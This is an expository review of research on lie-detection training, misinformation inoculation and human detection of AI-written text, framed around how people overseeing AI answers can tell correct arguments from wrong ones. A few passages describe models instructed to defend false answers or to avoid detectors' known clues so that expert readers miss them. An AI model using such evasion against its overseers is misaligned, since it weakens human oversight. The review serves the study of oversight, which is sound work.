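Part of this pattern is probably a change in response bias, but the table suggests a modest gain in discernment as well. A change in bias alone would have made people worse at judging truths, and on average they were not. The size of the gain is hard to estimate because results for truths varied widely. Six studies found that training significantly improved accuracy on truths, and three found that it significantly reduced it. Hauch and colleagues could not measure response bias directly because most studies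 did not report how often people answered "lie".

In percentages that Levine quotes from the earlier meta-analyses, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. Trained people were slightly more discerning (d' rose from about 0.18 to 0.28) and lost almost all of their truth bias (c fell from about 0.11 to nearly zero). If half of the statements are lies, training raises overall accuracy by two percentage points. If only a fifth are lies, it lowers overall accuracy slightly, from about 56.2% to 55.8%.

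In *Training to detect what?* (2008), Masip, Alonso and colleagues deliberately taught some participants useless signs of lying and others useless signs of truthfulness, and gave a third group no training. The trained participants' verdicts shifted strongly toward whatever they had been taught to look for, while the untrained group's did not change. So a list of warning signs can make people more suspicious even if every item on it is useless.

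Police training may have a similar effect. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used signal detection theory to combine earlier experiments and found that training and professional experience made people more likely to answer "deceit" without improving their discernment. Only two of the studies tested training, so this evidence is not conclusive. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment with the Reid technique, an interrogation method that thousands of American police officers learn each year. Students committed mock crimes and then denied them in interviews. Observers trained in the technique judged these denials less accurately than untrained observers, but with more confidence. A later study using interviews from real theft cases found a large benefit from Reid training, so the method may suit some material better than others. In Carro and colleagues' experiment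 with a single AI adviser, confidence also rose without accuracy. Training that has this effect gives overseers less reason to ask for help.

### When a bogus course works almost as well

If trained people catch more lies than untrained people, the content of the lesson may not be the reason, because anyone who has just had a lesson may pay closer attention or try harder. To control for this, Levine and four colleagues added a group in 2005 that received bogus training, the equivalent of a sugar pill in a drug trial.

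In the first, one group learned four signs that earlier research had linked to lying, another learned four that research had found to be unrelated to it, and a third had no training. The group taught the unrelated signs did best, followed by the untrained group, and the group taught the supposedly valid signs did worst. The researchers then counted how often each sign appeared in the recordings. Three of the four "valid" signs did separate lies from truths, but in these recordings they indicated honesty instead of lying. The recordings featured only two speakers.

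The advantage of the bogus course disappeared in the second experiment, so it was probably a fluke. In the final experiment, the researchers based the valid course on signs they had measured in the same recordings that participants would judge. Even so, people with valid training were right 58% of the time, only two points more than the 56% for people with bogus training. Untrained people were right 50% of the time. Both courses led people to call more statements lies, and accuracy improved only on lies.

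There is little evidence that lie-detection training is mostly a placebo effect, because bogus lessons do not usually make people more accurate. Hauch and colleagues pooled five experiments with bogus training or false feedback and found an average effect of g = 0.153, which is not statistically significant. Without Levine and colleagues' final experiment, the average was 0.032.

Added suspicion cannot explain the rise from 50% to 56% either. Half of the statements were lies, so a judge who cannot tell lies from truths will be right half the time, however suspicious they are. The people with bogus training must have noticed something useful or been lucky with two particular speakers. The result shows that a gain over an untrained group is poor evidence that people learned the signs they were taught.

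### People fail because the signs are weak

People all over the world mistakenly say they can recognize liars by their failure to make eye contact. An obvious remedy is to replace this false belief with a true one. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested whether wrong beliefs are the reason people fail to catch liars.

They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to describe how people judge something they cannot observe from signs they can. On one side, the model measures how strongly each sign is related to lying. On the other, it measures how strongly each sign is related to people's verdicts. People may then fail because they rely on the wrong signs, or because even the right signs reveal little. If a judge picks up nothing beyond the signs that the researchers measured, accuracy is roughly a product of three correlations:

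accuracy = (how well the signs predict lying) × (how well the judge's use of the signs matches their real value) × (how consistently the judge follows them)

The signs that influenced people's verdicts matched the actual signs of lying very well. For example, liars give somewhat fewer details than honest people, and judges tend to disbelieve accounts with few details. Across many signs, those more closely related to lying were also more closely related to people's verdicts, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. Eye contact, which people readily name as a sign of lying, was only weakly related to their verdicts (−0.15). An impression that the speaker was incompetent or ambivalent was much more strongly related. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely use the wrong signs, whatever they say they use, and that their accuracy is limited mainly because the signs are weak.

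That weakness limits what a course can achieve. In the figures Levine collects, the amount of detail is among the best of the frequently studied signs, and lies and truths differ on it by 0.30 standard deviations. If half of the statements were lies, a judge who relied on detail alone and used the best possible cutoff would be right about 56% of the time. Voice pitch would give about 54%, and eye contact 50%. In the terms used earlier for AI arguments, an account with less detail than that cutoff has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, roughly the same as an AI adviser acknowledging the user's view before correcting it.

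Within a single experiment, several weak signs together distinguish lies from truths better than one does. Levine cites a meta-analysis in which the signs measured in each study could, on average, classify 68% of that study's statements correctly. But the useful signs change from one study to the next, and a sign of lying in one set of recordings may be a sign of honesty in another. In Levine and colleagues' recordings, the two speakers differed from each other much more than their lies differed from their truths. Researchers who choose the best signs after seeing the data are partly describing the habits of particular speakers, so a course based on those signs will fail with new speakers.

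What people say is a better guide to whether they are lying than how they behave. In a survey reported by Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar*, 72% of the experts agreed that liars give fewer details. Yet knowing such signs does not seem to help people much. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people which of 17 features of a statement distinguish liars from truth-tellers, then had them judge four true and four false accounts of unpleasant experiences. The average participant was right about five or six of the 17 features. Participants who knew more rated true accounts as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14) but rated false accounts no differently. When they had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", knowledge was not significantly related to accuracy on either kind of account. The participants received no training, so the study does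 not show what a course on these features would do. Its results fit Hartwig and Bond's view that what people can say about lying has little to do with how well they detect it.

### What suspicion does to judgements of truths and lies

Making people warier may not improve their overall accuracy at detecting lies. Levine and Steve McCornack found that telling people they might hear lies reduced truth bias without eliminating it. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) summarizes later evidence that suspicion lowers accuracy on truths, raises it on lies, and makes little difference overall when there are equal numbers of each. This pattern would result if suspicion made people need less evidence to reject a statement. However, some experiments have found that suspicion had little effect on accuracy, or that moderate suspicion improved it.

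In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) tried to make people distrustful without mentioning distrust. They had some participants squint and others open their eyes wide while watching videos, on the theory that a facial expression can bring on the matching state of mind. In the first study, 93 students watched eight people deny having stolen money, four of them truthfully, and rated how deceptive each speaker seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. Students with wide eyes could tell liars from truth-tellers, giving liars an average of 4.22 and truth-tellers 3.27. Those who squinted rated truth-tellers as more deceptive, giving them 4.15 and liars 3.27.

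A second study, with 54 students and silent videos, added a group that received no instructions about their eyes. This group rated liars at 3.86 and truth-tellers at 3.63, a negligible difference. Squinting raised the rating for truth-tellers to 5.31, while the rating for liars, at 3.19, did not differ significantly from the other groups' ratings. Distrust made people doubt honest speakers more but did not help them catch liars. Students who squinted also named more false signs of lying, such as smiling or shifting posture, when they explained their ratings of honest speakers. Stel and colleagues took this as evidence that distrust makes people think deliberately, and so rely on their mistaken beliefs about liars.

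Levine agrees that distrust makes people misjudge honest speakers but rejects the explanation. Smiling and posture are useless as signs of lying, so someone who relies on them should perform at chance. To be wrong as consistently as the squinting students, a judge would need signs that were strongly misleading or an unusual set of speakers. Levine suspects that the speakers were unusual. Some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, and a study with only a few videos may happen to include too many of them.

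In their reply, *Response* (2021), Stel and van Dijk distinguish distrust from suspicion. A suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives and looks for more information, while a distrustful person already expects the worst, so findings about suspicion may not apply to distrust. They add that one of the false beliefs is the opposite of the truth, because people think liars move their hands more when they tend to move them less. They also note that false signs explained only part of the effect.

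The distinction may well be sound, but the point about hands does not make the explanation convincing. Only 28% of participants mentioned hand movements, which are weakly related to lying at best. The gap between honest and lying speakers in the second study was about two standard deviations, far too large for such a weak sign to produce. Each of that study's six combinations of instruction and speaker type had about nine students, who each saw one video. The safer finding, which both sides accept, is that distrust makes people less accurate at judging honest statements. Levine concludes in his summary that it also makes them more accurate at judging lies, but Stel and colleagues found no such improvement in their experiments.

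Even the untrained participants in such experiments know that some of the speakers may be lying, because the researchers ask them to judge. Levine points out that people rarely consider the possibility unprompted. For example, psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never notice. An overseer whose job is to approve or reject answers has at least been prompted to consider whether they are deceptive, while someone who consults a chatbot in the middle of other work may not have been.

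### What carries over to AI arguments

The part of lie-detection training that covers facial expressions, posture and tone of voice does not apply to written AI answers, but that part also helped least. Removing body language does not make people good judges of content, however. Bogaard and colleagues gave each participant a transcript, a sound recording or a video, and found no significant difference between the groups in how well they told true accounts from false ones.

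The more successful lessons, which focus on what speakers say, do not transfer easily to AI either. Most of them teach the marks of a real memory, but an AI system explaining a point of physics or aviation law is not recounting an experience. A person inventing an experience has to make up each detail and keep the story consistent, so detail is some evidence of honesty. Language models can easily produce details, whether accurate or not. An overseer who had learned from criteria-based content analysis to credit detailed accounts would probably accept more AI answers, both correct and incorrect.

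Lie-detection training teaches people to spot insincerity, but overseers of AI need to know whether an answer is correct. Theories of why liars give themselves away assume that lying feels different from telling the truth, because the liar is afraid, guilty or working harder to keep the story straight. An AI system can give a wrong answer with no intention to deceive, for example by repeating a common error. People do this too, and a perfect lie detector would clear a witness who is sincerely mistaken. Some experiments come closer to lying, because the researchers instructed a model to defend an answer they knew was false. Even then, the signs that a person is lying may not indicate that a model is wrong.

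The difficulty with new speakers has a close parallel in AI, where habits changed from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The effect on response bias should also carry over to AI, because the training itself causes it. Masip and colleagues produced this effect using signs that had no connection to the speakers.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by watching the liar. According to Levine, they do better when they can compare a statement with facts they already know or can look up, consider the speaker's motives, and ask questions. In an airport trial that Levine describes, security agents had two weeks of training, either in spotting suspicious behavior or in a method based on what passengers said. Researchers sent mock passengers through with false stories. The agents trained to spot suspicious behavior caught 3% of them, while those trained in the other method caught about two-thirds. Levine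 gives no figures for genuine travellers, so we can't compare how often the two groups wrongly suspected them.

People can sometimes use the same approach on AI answers. A quick search for early supersonic airliners would have exposed the false premise in the argument about supersonic flight. With other answers, such as a long proof or a forecast, a non-expert has no such fact to look up.

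## Does prebunking sharpen judgement or spread suspicion?

Lie-detection courses teach people to judge a speaker. Before people encounter misinformation, prebunking teaches them about misleading claims and arguments, which are closer to what the overseer of a written AI answer has to judge. Psychologists disagree about whether inoculation, the best-known form of prebunking, makes people better at telling true from false or just makes them believe less of everything.

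### How inoculation works

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A vaccine can contain a virus too weak to cause illness but strong enough to trigger the body's defenses. McGuire proposed that a weak attack on a belief could likewise prepare people to defend it against a strong one.

Prebunking first warns people that someone may attack a belief they hold, which gives them a reason to defend it. They then see a version of the opposing argument that is too weak to change their minds, usually because it comes with a refutation. This explains why the argument fails before they meet it at full strength. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an experiment on climate change that followed these steps. Participants learned that some political actors try to mislead the public, read facts and arguments against the misinformation,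 and then saw the misinformation. The preparation partly protected them against it.

Prebunking can protect people against arguments that the lesson did not refute. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* cites a meta-analysis in which inoculated people resisted new arguments about as well as the ones they had seen refuted. This matters for overseers, who cannot know in advance which wrong argument an AI system will use. But people who had merely become distrustful would also resist new arguments.

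*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* points out that the original theory is limited by its assumption that people's initial beliefs are accurate. An experiment that counts an unchanged mind as a success measures resistance, which is only useful to people who were right to begin with. Overseers often have no settled view, or a wrong one. Inoculating people to defend the confident wrong answers that Jones and colleagues recorded would have made those people harder to correct.

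In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) distinguish issue-based inoculation, which refutes a particular false claim, from technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognize a form of manipulation that appears in many claims. Either type can be passive, where people receive a ready-made refutation, or active, where they produce their own counterarguments, often in a game or quiz.

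A lesson on false dichotomies, which are arguments that present two options as if there were no others, might open with a warning that people sometimes win arguments by hiding options. The weakened example could be a politician's claim that a town must either close its library or let its roads fall apart. The lesson would then refute the claim by pointing out that the town could also borrow money, raise a tax or cut something else. This lesson is passive and technique-based. An active version would ask learners to find the missing options themselves or to invent a false dichotomy. An issue-based lesson would skip the general pattern and give residents the figures for their town's budget. Those figures would help them more with the library claim, but would not help them with a false dichotomy on another subject, such as a claim that a school must choose between discipline and kindness.

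### Games and videos

The best-known active inoculation is Bad News, an online game in which players produce fake news to gain followers and lose if their credibility meter falls to zero. Over about 15 minutes, they earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating other people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. People have played the game more than a million times. A related five-minute game, Go Viral!, covers COVID-19 misinformation and teaches players about fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. The World Health Organization, the United Nations and the UK Cabinet Office support it.

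Short videos reach more people because they can run as advertisements. *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) tested five of them, on emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and attacks on a person instead of their argument. According to Big Think, the videos last 90 seconds and avoid taking political sides. The researchers ran six randomized studies with 6,464 participants and a field study on YouTube. According to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025), people in the field study who saw a video as an advertisement became better at identifying manipulation techniques in headlines.

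### More discerning or just warier?

Early studies of the games focused on how much players' trust in fake news fell. Some researchers also collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or the paper entirely. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) included those ratings in a reanalysis of five papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. Participants had rated true and fake news items on seven-point scales before and after playing. Most of the papers also had a control group, which played Tetris or did nothing.

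Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured discernment as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. Unlike d', AUC does not depend on the bell-curve assumption. In the earlier worked example, the untrained judge would have an AUC of about 0.82 and the judge with sharper discernment about 0.90.

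Their measure of response bias uses the share of true items that a person accepts, a, and the share of fake items that the person accepts, b:

bias = ((1 − a)(1 − b) − ab) / ((1 − a)(1 − b) + ab)

This measure runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything, so its sign is opposite to that of c. The untrained judge would score −0.8 and the judge who is only more suspicious about −0.2. The table shows most of the results. Where participants took several tests after playing, the later figure is the average of those tests.

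| Experiment | Group | AUC before and after | Bias before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| | 102 controls | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Bad News, 2021, first experiment | 58 players | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| | 60 controls | 0.87, 0.86 | −0.21, −0.14 |
| Bad News, 2021, second experiment | 54 players | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.05, 0.20 |
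| | 56 controls | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.01, 0.03 |
| Go Viral!, 2021, second experiment | 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| | 235 controls | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Players' discernment barely improved, but their bias shifted towards rejection every time. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled the results as effect sizes on the same scale as g. Discernment improved by 0.17 among players and 0.09 among controls, a difference of 0.08 that was not statistically significant. The shift towards rejection was 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, a significant difference of 0.41. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people warier of all news.

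The evidence that prebunking adds suspicion is stronger than the evidence that it fails to improve discernment. The paper's statistics imply a margin of error of about −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference in discernment, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement.

Ratings of fake news usually fell further than ratings of true news. This seems to support the original researchers, but a change in bias can produce the same pattern without any change in discernment, as it did for the suspicious judge in the worked example. The choice of news items can exaggerate the effect. In the 2019 survey, which had no control group, the two true items were plainly reliable and the three fake ones were ambiguous. A player who had only become warier would lower their ratings of the ambiguous items but not the obvious ones, which would look like better discernment.

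In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report four repeats of the 2020 experiment, each run by a different team of students at the University of Victoria. The teams updated the tweets and used eight true ones instead of three to measure the effect on true news properly. Among people who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 and belief in true tweets by 0.51. The game had no detectable effect on discernment, and a Bayesian analysis favored no effect over some effect by about eight to one. However, one of the four teams found a slightly larger drop for false tweets than for true ones.

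Van der Linden and colleagues, who defend inoculation and whose lead author helped create Bad News, suggest that such suspicion may come from test design, because people can become more skeptical when a test contains more false items than true ones. Each team used 32 tweets, of which 24 were false, and 18 of the 21 in the 2020 experiment were false. Rejecting more items is sensible when most of them are false. However, the people who played Tetris rated the same tweets and became only slightly warier, so the mix of items cannot explain the shift by itself. It might still have made the game's effect larger than it would be on a news feed where most stories are true.

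The defenders have since published their own, larger reanalysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved participants' ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without increasing response bias. These findings contradict Modirrousta-Galian and Higham on both points, using the same general method and far more experiments.

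All 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, so their number may overstate the strength of this evidence. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an essay on the dispute, Stafford praises the reanalysis for its open data and advance registration, and moves somewhat towards believing that inoculation works. But if the group's experiments share a flaw, such as using fake news that is unrealistically easy to spot, pooling them will not remove it. Stafford also points to an experiment from another group in which skepticism increased but discernment did not improve.

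*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another synthesis of similar size, combined individual participants' data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. It found that inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discernment but made people more inclined to judge information false. Accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider whether something is true, had no significant effect on discernment or this bias. Paying people for correct judgements improved discernment without changing their bias, so they apparently had some ability to tell true from false that they did not normally bother to use.

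Inoculation may improve discernment only on the kind of test its developers use. That would explain the defenders' results and most of their critics' results, but not those of Graham and colleagues, who found no improvement on tweets modeled on the developers' own. It may also be possible to keep a game's benefits while reducing the suspicion. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report that discernment improved when players also practiced with feedback.

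### What happens to belief in true information

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies of inoculation in many forms, not just games and videos, with 42,530 participants. Inoculated people found misinformation less credible than control groups did (an effect of −0.36, from 31 studies) and real information more credible (0.20, from 26 studies). Discernment improved by 0.20 in the 12 studies that reported it.

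This is the best evidence that inoculation can do more than spread suspicion, because suspicion alone would have made people find real information less credible. But results varied enormously between studies, so some may have found losses despite the average gain. Lu and colleagues also measured discernment as the gap between ratings of real and false information, which a change in bias alone can widen.

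The content of the lessons also matters. Issue-based inoculation increased credibility more than technique-based inoculation did, and the gains for real information were greater on climate change than on other subjects. A lesson that refutes a false claim about the climate usually supplies true facts about it. People may then rate those facts as more credible because they have just learned them, which would not help them judge claims about other subjects. Issue-based lessons would help an overseer only where the likely errors are known in advance.

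On health topics, inoculation reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.28 but had no detectable effect on the credibility of real information (0.05) or on discernment (0.06). Only two health studies measured discernment, so that result could easily change. It is also unclear from the meta-analysis whether active lessons work better than passive ones. Lu and colleagues found that passive lessons worked better, but they counted videos as active, whereas van der Linden and colleagues count them as passive.

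A large experiment on climate disinformation was more discouraging. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) gave 6,816 people one of six short texts or none, then showed most of them 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation. One text stressed that 97% to 99% of expert climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The other five emphasized that the scientists were trustworthy, set out the pros and cons of climate policies, appealed to moral convictions, appealed to positive emotions, or asked people to judge information by its accuracy. Participants then completed several tasks, including sorting true climate statements from false ones.

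The disinformation made people worse at telling true statements from false ones (an effect of −0.14) and made them feel less positive about climate action (−0.33). The inoculations gave almost no protection against either, with every effect below 0.20. Yet five of the six inoculation texts had made people more motivated to resist persuasion, which in McGuire's terms means that the threat had registered.

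These texts were a weak form of inoculation, however. Each warned people about misleading information and reminded them of a general consideration, but most did not explain what was wrong with a misleading argument. Spampatti and colleagues also used a harder test than most researchers do, because people had to resist 20 messages in a row. An overseer who reads AI answers all day faces something similar.

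Media literacy courses, which teach people how to evaluate what they read and watch, have also produced mixed results. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which digital literacy training made older adults better at distinguishing fake news from real news. Adults over 65 see and share more false stories on social media than younger people, but they are better at telling true headlines from false ones in tests, so poor discernment alone does not seem to explain their sharing. An hour-long course in India did not improve discernment of health misinformation. Length may be part of the reason, since a meta-analysis of 28 media literacy courses on health found that those lasting five hours or more were more likely to work than those under an hour.

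### How long the effects last

Whether inoculation sharpens judgement or spreads suspicion, its effects wear off. According to van der Linden and colleagues, people continue to rate misinformation as less reliable for at least a week, and for three months or more if they receive boosters (brief reminders of the lesson). The effect of the inoculation video about emotional language fades faster. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research in which it declined within 48 hours, even on the simple task of recognizing the technique.

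An overseer would need to retain both a lower trust in misinformation and the ability to tell it from accurate information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the two 2021 experiments on Bad News, which followed players for months. In the first experiment, players rated the same news items immediately after the game and again one, five and 13 weeks after the first test. They remained warier throughout, but their discernment never improved. In the second, players had no tests between the first day and the ninth week, and by then the wariness had gone. The original researchers concluded that repeated testing had sustained the game's effect, much as a booster would. If they were right, the testing sustained suspicion, since discernment had not improved in the first place.

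The 30-experiment synthesis, however, found that discernment improved after three to four weeks, along with a stricter threshold for believing things. Discernment had not improved at first, so the later benefit is hard to explain as the effect of a lesson that people gradually forget. The experiments with long follow-ups may have differed from the others.

Researchers know even less about whether inoculation changes what people do outside a test. Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two advertising campaigns on Twitter, aimed at 967,640 users. Half were meant to see a 30-second video on emotional manipulation and half a video about how children learn. The researchers found no meaningful change in what these users posted and shared. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links led to unreliable sources.

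The null result is weak evidence about the inoculation video's effect, because Twitter's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw either video. If the inoculation video had led its viewers to post a fifth fewer unreliable links, the rate for the whole group would have fallen by just 1.5%, from 0.47% to about 0.46%. The team also showed that data this noisy could yield significant effects in opposite directions, depending on whether they compared a few hours or several days around the start of the campaign.

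### Spotting a technique and knowing whether a claim is true

Much of the dispute over inoculation may stem from what people have to recognize in the tests. In the Bad News experiments, researchers wrote most of the fake items themselves to illustrate the techniques that the game teaches, and took the true items from real news. In such a test, a conspiratorial tone is an excellent sign that an item is fake, because the researchers put it there. In the terms used earlier for AI arguments, the sign has a high likelihood ratio. The results show that players can recognize the techniques they were taught. How much this helps them outside the test depends on whether the same signs are more common in real falsehoods than in true claims.

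Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested people's ability to spot manipulation separately from their ability to judge accuracy. Their five studies, with 7,286 participants, used headlines based on actual true and false stories and varied whether the headlines were emotionally manipulative. People who had watched an inoculation video on emotional manipulation became better at spotting it, as in earlier studies, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

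The lesson did improve discernment when the researchers combined it with a prompt to think about accuracy, because people then believed more of the true headlines. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods work well together. The result also fits the finding about payment for correct answers, since in both cases people did better when they had a reason to focus on whether a claim was true.

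Supporters of technique-based inoculation can reply that manipulation is worth spotting even in a true story. Van der Linden and colleagues define misinformation to include anything misleading, such as a newspaper headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death was real, but the headline implied without evidence that the vaccine caused it. A reader can reasonably become a little less sure of such a story. Emotional language may also be a fair sign of falsehood in some settings. In a review of health misinformation that van der Linden and colleagues cite, 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments in misinformation than in factual information.

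An overseer of AI answers, by contrast, has to decide whether an answer is correct, however it is phrased, and emotional appeals are not an established sign of error there. People cannot identify some techniques without knowing the subject. The claim about the library and the roads is a false dichotomy if the town can borrow money or raise a tax, but it is accurate if the law forbids both and there is nothing else left to cut. A lesson can teach people to ask whether there is a third option, but only someone who knows the town's finances can answer. The AI's argument about supersonic flight would pass every check in the five videos, because its only fault was a false premise.

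## Does learning to spot machine-written text help people judge its arguments?

Researchers have also tried to teach people to recognize machine-written text. The skill seems relevant to overseers, because people who know the patterns of AI writing might be less easily impressed by it. People can learn it with enough practice, but the experiments test whether they can tell if a human or a machine wrote a text, not whether they can tell correct arguments from wrong ones.

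### Three short lessons

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them five passages from stories, local news articles or recipes. People had written about half of the passages, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had written the rest. Without training, evaluators correctly judged whether a person or GPT-3 had written a passage 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Other evaluators were right 57.9% of the time with text from GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2.

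The researchers then tried three short lessons on 1,170 new evaluators, who made 5,850 judgements. The first lesson was written instructions to watch for repetition and factual errors, and to be wary of relying on grammar, spelling or style. The second was three practice passages, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. In the third, each practice passage was paired with another so that a person had written one and a machine the other, and evaluators guessed which was the machine's.

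The table shows averages across stories, news and recipes. The second-to-last column gives d' for detecting machine-written text, calculated from the rates in the two columns before it.

| Lesson | Accuracy | Machine texts recognized | Human texts mistaken for machine texts | d' | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 49% |
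| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 53% |

Only the examples improved accuracy significantly, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Much of the rise in recognized machine texts came from evaluators being more willing to answer "machine", which also led them to misjudge more of the human texts. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers up by about 14 percentage points and accuracy by five.

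The evaluators' reasons help explain the poor results. In a sample of 150 explanations, untrained evaluators commented on form nearly twice as often as on content, and the most common subject was spelling, grammar and punctuation. People drew opposite conclusions from the same features. One wrote that "Usually AI has terrible grammer", while another took a missing comma as proof of a human author because a computer "would know better". A third chose "human" because the text "talked about love which robots know nothing about."

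After practice with examples, half of the reasons evaluators gave concerned content, up from a quarter. Closer attention to content could help an overseer, but Clark and colleagues did not test whether these evaluators also noticed more errors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites their figures as evidence that training does not make people good at detection.

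### Practice with feedback

Three passages is very little practice. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, without teaching them any signs of machine writing. Both passages in a pair continued the same text. The text's human author wrote one, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote the other. Participants had to pick the human one. About half learned the correct answer after each pair, while the others saw only their overall score at the end.

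Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Every pair contained one human-written and one AI-written text, so nobody could score better just by becoming more suspicious of AI, and the gain must reflect a better ability to tell the texts apart. For a choice between two texts, this ability (d') is √2 × z(accuracy), or about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without. The odds of a right answer also rose by about 5% with each further pair in the feedback group, while the other group showed no such improvement.

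Feedback changed calibration, the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 out of 7. But people without feedback were less accurate when they felt more confident, and their most confident answers were wrong more than half the time. In the feedback group, the most confident answers were usually right, though this finding is less certain because confidence did not significantly predict accuracy in that group after the researchers adjusted for other influences.

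Participants at first wrongly expected AI text to be static, formal and tightly connected, like an official document, which misled them when a human text had those qualities. They also assumed the more readable passage was human, although they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when a participant found the human text more readable. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high, so the belief had weakened but not disappeared. A few people without feedback were wrong so consistently that they had probably followed a bad rule throughout, but nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern.

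### People who write with AI every day

Some people are already very good at spotting machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing recognized 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones (a d' of roughly 0.1), but they were still fairly confident, at 4.0 out of 5. The five who often wrote or edited with AI recognized 93% and wrongly flagged about 3% (a d' of more than 3). These five judged 300 articles in all, including some that a model had paraphrased or deliberately disguised, and their majority vote was wrong about one.

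The sample was only five people, and the researchers sought out four of them after a first freelancer with that background did almost perfectly. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they did. The two results may be compatible, since the Czech study's question covered any use of AI, and a 100-word text gives readers less evidence than a whole article. People who edit AI drafts for a living also know which text the AI wrote, so they get something close to feedback every day.

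The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They noticed words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and lists of exactly three items. One noticed the names GPT-4o used, as 63% of its articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Such habits differ between models. One expert who had recognized 87% of GPT-4o's articles recognized only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, because its contractions and slang seemed human. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the experts' known clues, this expert recognized none of its articles.

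An overseer who needs to know whether AI wrote a text can now use software to check. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and almost never mislabeled human-written English texts as AI-written.

### What authorship reveals about correctness

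Overseers usually know that an AI system wrote the answer they are judging, so they rarely need to spot machine-written text. If a single model wrote all the answers, the wrong ones and the correct ones share the same common words and sentence patterns. A wrong answer is then about as likely to read like AI as a correct one (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so the style gives overseers almost no evidence about which answers are wrong.

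The detection studies can't show whether learning to spot machine-written text helps people judge its arguments, because they were not designed to measure judgements of truth. Russell and colleagues did not examine factual accuracy, and say that it was not a significant clue for their experts. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its continuations need not be factually correct as long as the style fitted. Clark and colleagues listed factual errors among the signs in their written instructions, but a reader has to know the facts to use that sign. One evaluator thought a passage seemed machine-written because it listed many facts.

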